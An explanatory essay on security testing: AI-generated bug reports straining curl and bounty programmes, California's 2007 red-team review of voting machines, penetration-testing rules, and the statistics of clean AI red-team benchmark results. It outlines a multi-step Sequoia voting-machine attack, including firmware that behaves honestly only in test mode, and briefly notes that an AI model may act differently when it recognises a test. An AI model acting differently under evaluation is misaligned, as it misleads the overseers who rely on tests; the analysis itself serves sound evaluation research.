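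Many flaws may remain in code even after a capable AI system has searched it once and found few. When Anthropic's Mythos model first scanned curl, the scan led to one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity, and many people took this as a sign of how thoroughly others had already checked the code. Yet by the time *The pressure* appeared, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for the project, with half the release cycle still to go.

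### When checking costs more than searching

Bounties made sense when finding a flaw was the hard part. Someone had to search for days or weeks and then spend more time proving that the flaw was real, and the reward paid for some of that work. Stenberg says that producing the proof, once a complicated part of the job, is now "just a prompt or two". Triage has not sped up as much. Each report still takes the curl team hours to days, and the better reports take longer because the team can't dismiss them at a glance.

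In September 2025 curl received three or four reports a week. If each took four hours to handle, the team needed about 14 hours a week. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* mentions about ten new reports a day. Seven days of reports at that rate would take about 280 hours, which is full-time work for all seven people who were on the security team in 2025.

Paying for more reports does little good when a project can't deal with the ones it has. The Internet Bug Bounty stopped accepting submissions on 27 March 2026, and HackerOne explained that the balance between finding flaws and fixing them had shifted. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* announced that the project could no longer offer rewards as a result. The software company Nextcloud also suspended payments, and Heise's *Due to AI* reports that it now accepts only findings that people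 have checked by hand and can prove with screenshots. GitHub made a milder change in July, splitting its bounty into a public scheme and a private one, according to Hale's (2026) *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

Companies still run bounties despite these closures. Google paid a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, even though changes to its Chrome rewards could reduce individual payments. A company with paid staff can check many more reports than a volunteer project can.

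curl has tried to share the work instead. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and repair them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users get the repair. Stenberg sees no way to avoid this, but limits the practice to flaws below "high" because those are "not terrible". Some people also worried that searchers would post serious flaws in public by mistake. Stenberg thinks the risk is low, because searchers almost never understate what they have found. The project can't simply ignore minor vulnerabilities, because somebody else can appeal and have a CVE number issued anyway.

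AI search may also weaken the best argument for inviting many people to search. Maillart and colleagues valued new searchers because each one thought differently, but a hundred people who give the same model similar instructions will probably find many of the same flaws. Stenberg already sees detailed duplicate reports from people who seem to be using the same tools. Attackers can use those tools too, so they may find a flaw at about the same time as the people who report it, and can exploit it before anyone reads the report.

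## Voting machines under both kinds of test

A fair comparison of compliance testing and open-ended testing would put the same product through both. The testing of US voting machines came close to this. Private laboratories checked the machines against a federal standard and recommended them for approval. In 2007, California hired computer scientists to attack three of the systems that had passed.

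### What the private laboratories examined

The Federal Election Commission had issued the standard, called the Voting System Standards, in 2002. A manufacturer hired approved laboratories, which reported to the National Association of State Election Directors. If the association accepted the reports, it qualified the system, and each state then decided whether to allow it.

One of these systems, made by Diebold, consisted of touchscreen machines, ballot scanners and a central computer running a program called GEMS, which added up the votes. The laboratory Wyle tested the hardware and the firmware (the software built into the voting machines), and a second laboratory, Ciber, tested GEMS and related programs.

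*Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System* (Hoke and Kettyle, 2007) found the two laboratories' reports very different. Wyle described its methods and analysed its results in detail. But its source code review seemed to rely largely on automated tools that check for breaches of coding rules, so it concentrated on the form of the code. Wyle also listed requirements it had not tested, including one that the system must protect votes and audit records from improper entry or retrieval during an election.

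Ciber may have tested that requirement, but its 16-page report on GEMS consisted mostly of generalities drawn from the standard and didn't explain what Ciber had tested or found.

Ciber also seems to have overlooked JResult Client, a program Diebold had written to publish results on election night. The program appeared in a file listing attached to one of Ciber's reports, but Hoke and Kettyle found no evidence that Ciber had examined its code or asked about it. California had prohibited unlisted Diebold software on computers that ran GEMS, yet Diebold instructed technicians in an internal guide to install this program.

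Another system, made by Hart InterCivic, had similar problems. *Documentation Review of the Hart InterCivic System 6.2.1 Voting System* (Hall and Quilter, 2007) found that readers often couldn't tell from the laboratories' reports which methods the testers had used. The two laboratories had not tested some relevant requirements, and dividing the work between them had contributed to serious gaps.

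By then federal officials had doubts about Ciber too. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which was taking over certification, had both laboratories assessed in July 2006 (Freeman, 2006, *Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report*). *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* (Drew, 2007) reported that the EAC had temporarily barred Ciber, which had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, from approving new machines. Officials had found that Ciber wasn't following its own quality-control procedures and couldn't document that it was carrying out all the required tests. In June 2007 the EAC's executive director asked the commissioners to approve ending the review of Ciber's application for accreditation (Wilkey, 2007, *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER’s application*).

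California's results therefore compare skilled attackers with a compliance test that was sometimes done badly. They don't show how the attackers would have fared against machines that a careful laboratory had checked.

### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

Debra Bowen, California's Secretary of State, commissioned the University of California to conduct the Top-to-Bottom Review of three voting systems, made by Diebold, Hart and Sequoia. Separate teams read each system's source code, studied its documents and tried to break into it. Another group tested whether voters with disabilities could use the machines.

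Five other certified systems were due for examination. According to Government Technology, the vendors of four declined because they didn't expect any county to use those systems after 1 January 2008. The fifth was InkaVote Plus, used in Los Angeles, whose vendor, ES&S, sent its materials too late. The state therefore tested almost every system that vendors wanted to keep in use, rather than picking out those that looked weak, so the results are more representative than a collection of famous failures.

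The red teams had about five weeks to attack the systems. According to Bishop's *Overview of Red Team Reports* (2007), they made no assumptions about procedures that counties or vendors might use to compensate for a flaw. Under those conditions, they compromised all three systems.

Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues, in *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System*, give the fullest public account of an attack. Their team of eight from Santa Barbara worked on the Sequoia system from 12 June to 10 July. One of the attacks they built and tested went like this:

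1. An attacker slips a prepared USB drive in among the drives that officials use to set up the election.
2. An official plugs it into the computer that manages the election. Sequoia had configured Windows to run programs on such drives automatically, so a malicious program installs itself without any visible sign.
3. The program waits for someone to insert a results cartridge, the memory card that carries the ballot to a voting machine, and alters its contents.
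4. When officials load the ballot into the voting machine, the altered data exploits a programming error and replaces the machine's firmware.
5. The new firmware counts correctly during the pre-election accuracy test, because the machine has a special test mode that the firmware can detect. It starts changing votes when the real election begins.

The voting machine also printed a paper record for the voter to check. In one version of the attack, the firmware printed the altered vote. If the voter noticed, the firmware allowed a correction and then stopped altering votes for a while. This works only if many voters don't check the paper closely, and *Are Your Votes Really Counted?* (Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues, 2008) cites experiments suggesting that voters seldom check it closely.

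The attackers didn't need Sequoia's source code for any of this. They extracted the firmware from a machine and worked from that.

*Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen’s ‘Top-To-Bottom Review’ of Voting Systems* (Levy, 2007) gives an activist's notes of what Bishop told a hearing on 30 July about the other two systems. The Diebold server was vulnerable to well-known attacks using widely available software. On the Hart system, the testers gained access to an undocumented account and replaced firmware. They could also use a listening device to pick up the audio version of a ballot from a distance and learn how someone was voting.

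Bishop described the findings as a lower bound. Vendors had supplied information late, and all the team members believed they would have found more with more time. The team reading Diebold's documents received two important sets of technical papers on 13 July, the day its analysis was supposed to end.

### An earlier evaluation that found the system secure

In October 2006, before the red team's test, a firm called Pacific Design Engineering had looked for weaknesses in Sequoia's system on behalf of Alameda County and concluded that it was "inherently secure". The firm had noticed some of the problems the red team later found, including fixed encryption keys and the general weaknesses of Windows, but thought that better procedures and network security would deal with them.

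One of its reasons was that Sequoia's voting machines ran a private operating system, which outsiders could not obtain and study as they could Windows or Linux. Vigna and colleagues found that this system made their work easier, because its simple memory layout helped them predict where their malicious code needed to go.

One vulnerability assessment of the system was favourable, but a red team broke the system less than a year later. The firm knew about several of the weaknesses, and the main difference was that the red team tried to exploit them.

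### What better compliance testing could have caught

Some of the flaws broke written rules, so a careful laboratory should have found them, but even a good check against the standard would probably have missed others. The table's second column is a judgement based on the reports by Vigna, Balzarotti, Hoke and their colleagues.

| Flaw | Would a careful compliance test have caught it? |
|---|---|
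| Sequoia's firmware contained an interpreter, a program that runs commands as it reads them | Yes. The standard banned interpreted code, with limited exceptions |
| Diebold's server contained the unapproved JResult Client | Yes. It was in the file listing |
| A program checked the length of its input incorrectly, so an attacker could overwrite memory | Perhaps not. A reviewer looking for a length check would have found one |
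| Malicious software could spread from the election office to voting machines | Probably not. The attack combined weaknesses in several components |
| Altered firmware could behave well during the accuracy test | Probably not. The machine was designed to have a separate test mode |

The interpreter is a particularly clear example of compliance testing failing. One of its commands could change a counter that Sequoia's representatives had described as tamper-proof, and another could overwrite the firmware. The red team used the interpreter in several attacks but could have succeeded without it.

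Later in 2007, Balzarotti and colleagues, from the same team, tested an ES&S system for Ohio and showed that a virus could spread from a single voting machine to the central computer and on to other machines. Both this system and Sequoia's were certified, and the source code of each officially complied with at least one standard. The researchers thought these standards were not written with security in mind, and that even if they had been, a simple checklist would not have been enough.

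### What the state decided

On 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval of the Diebold, Hart and Sequoia systems and reapproved them with conditions. The California Secretary of State's index of documents for each system includes special rules for counting some ballots by hand after an election. Balzarotti and colleagues correctly write that California "decertified" the systems, but the word could suggest that counties had to stop using them. The state had little time to replace them before the presidential primary in February 2008.

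Bowen also withdrew approval of InkaVote Plus, then approved it with conditions in January 2008 after a separate review. In a critical blog post, *Testers for CA Secretary of State Finds LA County’s ES&S E-Voting System*, Friedman reports that subcontractors of a private consultancy did the review and found the system open to hacking and fraud. The stakes were lower than for a machine that counts votes. *InkaVote Plus Red Team Security Penetration Test* (2007) explains that Los Angeles used the polling-place device only to read ballots aloud and check them for mistakes, and that another system counted the votes.

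### Did the attackers ignore how elections really work?

The vendors and most of the county officials who spoke at the July hearing complained that the review had left out the procedures that protect real elections. According to Levy's notes, Sequoia's representative pointed to warehouse cameras, audit logs and laws against tampering, and said the review had taken the machines out of their normal surroundings and put them "almost literally out in the street". Sequoia also argued that California already had a defense against firmware that works correctly during tests but not in elections. The state used parallel testing, in which officials set some machines aside on election day and run them as if voters were using them.

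Hart's representative argued more generally that people should judge security by how likely an attack is. He complained that they held electronic systems to an absolute standard while ignoring the weaknesses of paper ballots, which someone could also steal by distracting a poll worker.

Bishop and Bowen had explained why the review left out procedures before the vendors spoke. Bishop said that each of California's 58 counties had its own procedures and that the teams had no time to evaluate them. Even excellent procedures don't help if people don't follow them. Bowen compared the review to a roof inspection. A roofer needs to see the roof without the tarpaulins and buckets, and the owner can decide afterwards whether the tarpaulins and buckets are good enough.

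The vendors had a point about likelihood. The red teams showed what someone with the right access could do, but they didn't estimate the chance that anyone would get that access, avoid detection and change a result. They also didn't look for evidence that anyone had already done so. A county deciding whether to replace its machines would also need to know how likely an attack was.

But the review did test some of the safeguards the vendors were relying on. Sequoia's own representatives put protective seals on the voting machines, and the testers easily bypassed the seals. Balzarotti and colleagues also note that machines often spent a week or more before an election away from warehouses and their cameras, in places such as school gyms or an official's garage.

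Diebold's documents give another reason to doubt the vendors' argument. The security policies it filed with Ciber were considerably stricter than those in its customer manuals, so counties could hardly have followed the stricter procedures, which nobody had told them about. The server Diebold supplied for the review, which it said matched what counties received, had no password policy and didn't record security events in the Windows logs.

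Detecting an attack doesn't always make it possible to repair the damage. Vigna and colleagues imagine a machine that reports 5,400 votes when only 5,000 people came to vote. Officials would know something was wrong, but not which 400 votes to remove.

### Kelsey's plan for attacks inside certification

California's review was a one-off. A year earlier, Kelsey had drafted a plan to make such attacks a regular part of federal certification. The committee advising the EAC had asked for the plan in a resolution that California's red teams also followed. The committee wanted testers to have the complete source code, the documents and working machines. Testers were to consider well-funded attackers and conspiracies, including ones involving the vendor's staff.

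Under Kelsey's plan, the vendor would also have to explain which safeguard was meant to stop each kind of attack. The testers would check that reasoning, then look for ways around the safeguards. They would review the election procedures as well, to see whether officials could realistically follow them, what would happen if they didn't, and whether anyone would notice. This would have answered much of the criticism that California later received.

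The most original part of the plan was a list of "intermediate attack goals". Reaching one wouldn't necessarily change an election, but it would prove that an important protection had failed. Kelsey's examples include:

- installing any software on a voting machine without authorisation;
- using control of one voting machine to tamper with the computer that adds up the votes;
- causing an event that the machine should log, without leaving an entry in the log;
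- working out the order in which people voted from a machine's memory.

Achieving a goal had to demonstrate a security failure that the tester could prove unambiguously and that was serious enough to justify rejecting the system.

Kelsey designed these goals partly in response to an earlier study by the firm RABA, whose testers had attacked a Diebold system. They found, for example, that the passwords protecting its smart cards were in source code that someone had accidentally posted online, and that nobody had fixed known flaws in the GEMS server. This was one of the studies in which testers seemed to run out of time while there were still flaws to find. Kelsey noticed that they had spent a substantial part of their time turning flaws into complete attacks, even when the flaw alone was enough to cast doubt on the system.

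Intermediate goals let testers stop sooner. In the Sequoia attack, the team would have reached one as soon as it replaced the firmware in step 4. It could then have reported the failure and moved on to the components it didn't have time to examine properly.

The goals also encourage vendors to build several layers of protection. An attacker should never gain control of a voting machine, but if that happens, the central computer should still be safe. A vendor can't defend a weak second layer by saying that the first will hold, because breaking the second layer counts as a separate failure.

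Finally, agreeing on the goals beforehand leaves less room to negotiate or dispute the verdict. Kelsey worried that a laboratory's decision might otherwise become a bargain between the laboratory and a vendor "who is writing checks." Sequoia disputed the importance of attacks that the red team had actually carried out, so it would probably have dismissed an unfinished attack even more readily.

A system would also fail automatically if the testers demonstrated a complete attack, if the vendor's security argument ignored a relevant goal, or if the system's procedures didn't work or were obviously impractical. It would also fail if it contained a component with a known weakness that an attacker could use to reach a goal.

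Kelsey left several problems unsolved. A vendor could strengthen the machine it submitted for testing, much as a carmaker might reinforce a car before a crash test. Testers with a small budget might find only the most obvious flaws. Kelsey also didn't know how the EAC would judge whether a laboratory could do this work, and called this "a hard problem".

The plan could also give testers either a few broad goals or many narrow ones. Kelsey leaned towards broad goals because they left testers free to choose their methods, but accepted that results would then be less consistent between teams. The plan makes the criterion for failure repeatable, but not the testers' search for vulnerabilities.

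### The 2007 draft rules

NIST's discussion draft *Open Ended Vulnerability Testing of Voting Machines* (November 2006) warned that this kind of testing made little sense for a system designed without security in mind, because such a system "will never pass". California's test results the following summer supported that prediction.

The draft federal guidelines of 2007 turned the idea into detailed rules. Their chapter *Test Methods* called for a team with at least three security experts and an election expert with eight years' experience. Together, the team members needed long experience in software engineering, information security, penetration testing and voting systems. They would have had to spend at least twelve staff weeks on the test, or three weeks each for a team of four. The Santa Barbara team may have spent as many as 32 staff weeks on Sequoia's system, if all eight members worked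 full time, and still called its evaluation incomplete.

Under the draft's strict rules, a system failed if any one person could violate a security goal while everyone else followed the vendor's procedures. Vendors therefore got credit for good procedures but couldn't assume that every insider was honest. A system also failed if it had unidentified software or if someone could alter its event log without detection.

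Testers only had to explain plausibly how a flaw could change an election's outcome, stop people voting or reveal their votes, without demonstrating an attack. This standard was looser than Kelsey's intermediate goals, which testers had to achieve. It saves more time but gives a vendor more to argue about, since people can disagree about what is plausible.

Under the draft, testers also had to look for malicious code planted in the system. NIST's 2006 paper had excluded this search from the main goals, and California's reviewers hadn't attempted it. The Multics back doors suggest the earlier caution was sensible.

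### Required by law, but with few details

Federal certification didn't require penetration testing until late 2022, fifteen years after the 2007 draft. Some testing took place in the meantime, but it could be much smaller than the draft called for. Freeman, Craft, and McGregor Group (2014) reported on a test in which three people spent five days attacking a Dominion system. That is three staff weeks, a quarter of the draft's minimum, but the testers still recovered a ballot from the system's network traffic.

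The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) adopted its current standard, version 2.0 of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG 2.0), in February 2021. It also asked for new accreditation rules that would cover a laboratory's ability to do penetration tests. The laboratories received accreditation under those rules in November and December 2022. Since then, according to the EAC's *NDAA and EAC Penetration Testing Policy* (2026), every system submitted for certification under either the old or the new guidelines has had to undergo a penetration test.

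In July 2025, Hart's Verity Vanguard 1.0 became the first system certified to VVSG 2.0, more than four years after the standard was adopted. The Election Assistance Commission cautioned in *The EAC Announces First Certified Voting System to Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* that states still had to test, approve and buy the system before anyone could vote on it. Systems certified under the older guidelines remain certified, so a voter may use a federally certified machine that never had a federally required penetration test.

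In December 2025, Congress passed a law giving the EAC 180 days to make penetration testing part of certification (section 6805 of the defence authorisation act for 2026). The law also requires the commissioners to vote on which organisations may do the testing, based on their competence. In a memo of 15 June 2026, the EAC told election officials that its existing policy met these requirements.

The section is much less specific than the 2007 draft. It sets no minimum effort, doesn't say who must be on the team, and has no rule for when a system fails the test. The EAC could set such rules itself, but the law would also allow a short test by a small team. The EAC's memo says manufacturers and laboratories manage the tests, so the conflict of interest that worried Kelsey may still exist.

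The memo leaves out how many systems have failed, what the testers found and how long they worked, so it can't show whether the tests since 2022 have made voting machines more secure. The most useful evidence would be the rules of engagement and staff weeks for each test, and the flaws that vendors had to fix before certification.

California has kept open-ended testing in its own approval process, where the Secretary of State now requires a full source code review and penetration testing. For one version of Los Angeles County's new system, the Secretary of State's staff chose the testing company through a state contract, which gave the vendor less control over who did the work. But a finding doesn't necessarily block approval. In a February 2026 report on a later version, staff explain that problems that don't break a legal requirement go back to the vendor to "address the issues procedurally".

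## What a clean test result proves

If a system passes a fixed test, a short calculation shows which failure rates the result makes unlikely. If a search for vulnerabilities finds nothing, what that proves depends on how often the same search would have succeeded against a system known to be insecure, and test reports rarely include that figure.

### No failures in 520 prompts

Suppose an AI model gives harmful answers to a fraction p of prompts of a certain kind, and an evaluator draws n such prompts independently. The model passes each one with probability 1 − p, so the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ.

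Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this formula to AI safety tests such as AdvBench, a widely used benchmark with 520 prompts. If a model passes all 520, the evaluator can ask how high its failure rate could be before such a result became surprising. Setting the chance of a clean sheet to 5% gives

(1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057.

If the true failure rate were above 0.57%, 520 trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time, so 0.57% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. The "rule of three" approximates this bound as 3/n after n trials with no failures, which here gives 3/520, or 0.58%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for a small failure rate p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p.

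The model could still fail quite often. If its true failure rate is one in a thousand, it has a 59% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of passing all 520 prompts, but it would give about 1,000 harmful answers to a million prompts of this kind. The table gives Kaur's figures for other rates. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review had 2,100 items.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean sheet, 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed to cut the chance to 5% |
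|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but often they aren't. Benchmark writers tend to produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. If the 520 prompts come in families of 25 and ρ is only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the test is equivalent to one with about 153 independent prompts. The upper bound rises from 0.58% to about 2%. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and recommends modeling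 the dependence statistically in formal reports.

Taking several answers to each prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced at least one harmful answer. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, but the report didn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. A reader can work out the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which is more relevant to users because they receive individual answers.

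### How far a clean sheet should change an opinion

Somebody deciding whether to release a model wants to know how likely it is to be unsafe, and an upper bound doesn't give that probability. Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the test result if the system is unsafe divided by its chance if the system is safe. Multiplying the odds before the test that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after it.

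Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 1,000 prompts, which would be unacceptable, or one in 2,000, which would be tolerable. The chance of seeing no failures in 520 prompts is 59% at the unacceptable rate and 77% at the tolerable one. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that the failure rate is unacceptable only from 50% to 44%. If the two rates were one in 100 and one in 200, the same result would lower it to 7%.

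How much evidence a regulator needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one should want the odds of danger no higher than 1 to 100. Kaur starts from even odds, still compares each failure rate with half that rate, and calculates that reaching this threshold takes 915 clean prompts for failures at one in 100 and 92,097 for failures at one in 10,000. Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Benchmarks can support strong claims about common failures, but no affordable benchmark would be large enough for the rarest ones.

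### Why the bound doesn't limit an attacker

This arithmetic applies only to inputs like those in the test. The Multics back door, for example, opened to a secret 72-bit key. A tester who tried a million random keys would almost certainly find nothing, and could correctly conclude that fewer than about three random keys in a million opened the door. That rate would not apply to the attackers, who had the key and could open the door every time.

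Kaur states the general point in terms of two distributions, Q for the test inputs and P for the inputs the system receives in use. If every failure lies in a region that Q almost never reaches and P nearly always does, the system can pass the test and then fail nearly all the time. Only an assumption that connects P with Q rules this out. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users, and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This shows, unsurprisingly, that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

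The assumption can be reasonable for ordinary users. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) uses the defects that earlier users ran into to estimate the chance that the next user will run into an undiscovered one. In simulations with samples of 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true figure was 27.7%, so the method erred slightly on the safe side. It works because the next user resembles the earlier ones, which an attacker does not, since an attacker looks for inputs that nobody else has tried.

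It is also hard to reason from tested inputs to untested ones. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) cites the computer scientist John Rushby's comparison of software with bridges. Engineers can load a bridge at a few critical points and predict how the rest will behave, because physical behaviour changes smoothly, but software can run entirely different code when one character of the input changes.

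### When a search finds nothing

If attackers search, testers should too, but that makes it less obvious what counts as a trial. When a red teamer tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the earlier answers, the prompts aren't independent trials. Kaur counts the whole adaptive campaign as one trial. For a second trial, another person (or an automated attacker with a new random seed) has to start again without access to anything from the first campaign.

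Someone who wrongly counted the hundred prompts as separate trials would report an upper bound of 3%. If the whole campaign counts as one trial (n = 1), the same formula gives an upper bound of 95%, at 95% confidence, on the chance that such a campaign succeeds, which is almost no information. Five independent campaigns that all failed would lower the bound to 45%.

Automated testing has the same difficulty. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program and checks for crashes. Böhme describes a security company whose fuzzer helped to certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) borrows a better rule from ecologists, who estimate how many species they haven't seen yet. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs without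 an error, and 20 of the program's behaviours have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next input reveals an error is at most about 20 in a million.

That estimate depends on the fuzzer generating inputs the same way throughout. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and make variations on them. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign as a result. They call this "adaptive bias" and propose new estimators to deal with it. No estimator helps with a flaw that the fuzzer triggers but can't recognise, such as one that quietly gives a user extra privileges.

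Kaur asks how often the whole campaign succeeds against unsafe systems and how often against safe ones, which avoids counting individual attempts. The table compares two invented campaigns, each run against 100 unsafe systems and 100 safe ones. Both succeed against 90 of the unsafe systems, but one also succeeds against 10 of the safe systems and the other against 85.

| | Campaign that beats 10% of safe systems | Campaign that beats 85% of safe systems |
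|---|---|---|
| Clean results from 100 unsafe systems | 10 | 10 |
| Clean results from 100 safe systems | 90 | 15 |
| Share of clean results that come from unsafe systems | 10% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean result | 10/90 ≈ 0.11 | 10/15 ≈ 0.67 |

With the 10% campaign, one clean result cuts the probability of danger from 50% to 10%. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to give equally strong evidence that the failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. With the 85% campaign, a clean result leaves the probability of danger at 40%. Five independent clean results from the 85% campaign give a ratio of about 0.13 (0.67⁵), which is slightly weaker evidence than one clean result from the 10% campaign.

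Evaluators usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful behaviour. Two campaigns that each scored 90% against unsafe systems would look equally good, even if one of them also often "succeeded" against safe systems. That can happen when the scorer counts harmless answers as harmful, or when the testers set themselves a trivial goal. Similarly, if penetration testers always report something, their findings don't distinguish a weak system from a strong one.

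### Positive controls

Evaluators can't measure the 90% on the system under test, because they don't yet know whether that system is unsafe. They need to run the same campaign against a positive control, a system known to have the flaw or the dangerous ability. Kaur says AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none report how often their tests succeed on them. Without that rate, no one can calculate how much evidence of safety a clean result provides.

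BuggyCart, the online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, was a positive control for commercial scanners. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) describes a similar check on CSA and Infer, two tools that search source code for mistakes. The researchers ran both on 69 versions of a program, each with one planted buffer overflow. Infer gave no warning at any of the planted flaws. CSA gave warnings at the right place in 11 versions, but they were about something else. A clean report from either tool would therefore not be evidence that a program is free of flaws of this kind. The paper concludes more cautiously that the planted flaws might be a poor way to compare such tools. This is a difficulty with controls, because a tester may miss an artificial flaw and find natural ones, or the reverse.

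One control isn't enough either, because even ten leave a campaign's true success rate uncertain. If a campaign succeeds against nine out of ten reference systems, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. Suppose it also succeeds against 10% of safe systems. A clean result then divides the odds of danger by nine if the true rate is 90%, but only by about two if it is 56%.

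The success rate against safe systems is harder to measure, since the evaluator would need systems known to be safe. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible value, so that any error understates the evidence. The control should also behave like the target, which may not hold if an AI model acts differently when it recognises a test.

### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

As the NIST researchers pointed out, one successful attack refutes a claim that a system is secure. The only doubt is whether the attack worked. If the testers report a false success 1% of the time, a reported success multiplies the odds that the system is vulnerable by about 100.

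A claim about how often a system fails is different. If the unsafe failure rate is one in 1,000 and the safe rate is one in 2,000, exactly one failure in the same 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 1.54, while no failures divides them by 1.3. The failure is stronger evidence, but not by much. The gap widens quickly as failures get rarer. With rates of one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, a single failure still nearly doubles the odds, while no failures hardly changes them.

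Kaur correctly calculates that a clean sheet and a single failure carry equal weight when the unsafe rate is about one in 750, and that above this rate the clean sheet is the stronger evidence. In Kaur's comparison, one failure in 520 prompts is evidence of danger only if the unsafe rate is below about one in 375. If the unsafe model fails on one prompt in 100 and the safe model on one in 200, for example, the evaluator expects about five failures from the unsafe model and two or three from the safe one. A single failure is fewer than expected from either, so it is evidence for the safer model.

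Kaur acknowledges that some of the paper's inputs are assumptions. The failure rates are plausible values rather than measurements, because published estimates of how often leading models fail are scarce. The success rates of 90%, 85% and 10% are illustrations and don't describe any real campaign. The arithmetic holds for any rates, but the conclusion that existing benchmarks are adequate for one kind of harm and not for another depends on the true rates.

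The largest gap concerns adaptive search for rare harms. Kaur's result that failures ten times rarer need ten times as many trials assumes that the trials are roughly independent. A good adaptive search might need far fewer, as the TENEX password attack did by using feedback from the machine. Kaur suspects that if a model adopts a single strategy once it detects a test, this would limit what any search could learn. Kaur has not proved this, and calls the question the most important one left open.

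### Estimating the flaws that two teams missed

Most searches of a complicated product find something, and it is then useful to estimate how much they missed. Biologists have a similar problem when they count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If many of the second batch have marks, the population is probably small. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) proposed applying this method, capture-recapture, to security flaws by hiring three or more independent teams to penetration-test the same target.

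With two teams the calculation is simple. Suppose team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same.

1. Team B found 10 of team A's 20 flaws, which suggests that team B finds about half of what is there.
2. If team B's 15 flaws are half the total, there are about 30.
3. The teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain.

In general, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found and m is the number both found. This formula is unreliable for small numbers, so statisticians often prefer Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 29.5 here. A smaller overlap raises the estimate sharply. If the teams had only three flaws in common, the simple formula would give 100 and Chapman's would give 83.

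The method does not help when both teams find nothing. The simple formula then divides zero by zero, and Chapman's gives an estimate of zero flaws, which it would be careless to report.

It also depends on several assumptions that security testing tends to break:

- **The product stays the same.** If the vendor repairs team A's flaws before team B starts, team B can't find them again. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which code reviewers deliberately leave their findings unrepaired to see whether the next group of testers finds them.
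- **The teams work independently.** Teams that use the same tools find the same flaws, which makes the total look too small. Teams that divide the product between them have little overlap, which makes it look too large.
- **Every flaw is equally easy to find.** Both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, so the large overlap suggests that little remains.
- **Somebody can tell when two reports describe the same flaw.** *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts how errors in genetic identification create "ghost" animals that nobody ever recaptures, which inflates the count. Two descriptions of one flaw that nobody matches up have the same effect.

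Uneven difficulty is probably the worst problem for security, because the flaws that matter most may be the hardest to find. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated pairs of people checking software that contained 30 defects. When all the defects were easy to find and both inspectors were good, the median estimate from Chapman's formula was exactly right. When 20 of the 30 were hard to find, the median estimate with the same inspectors fell to about 14. When all 30 were hard to find and the inspectors were average, it was between four and five. The paper still recommended Chapman's formula for deciding whether to inspect a document again, because a rough estimate can lead to the right decision and the usual practice was never to inspect twice.

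A wrong estimate may also look just like a right one. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from every log, in experiments where the true number was known. In the main live experiment, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs scored. In a separate simulation, Theodoro increased the losses by a fifth for actions that one of the records could never show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. Theodoro advises checking the assumptions by examining how the records came about, because the estimate itself does not show whether they hold.

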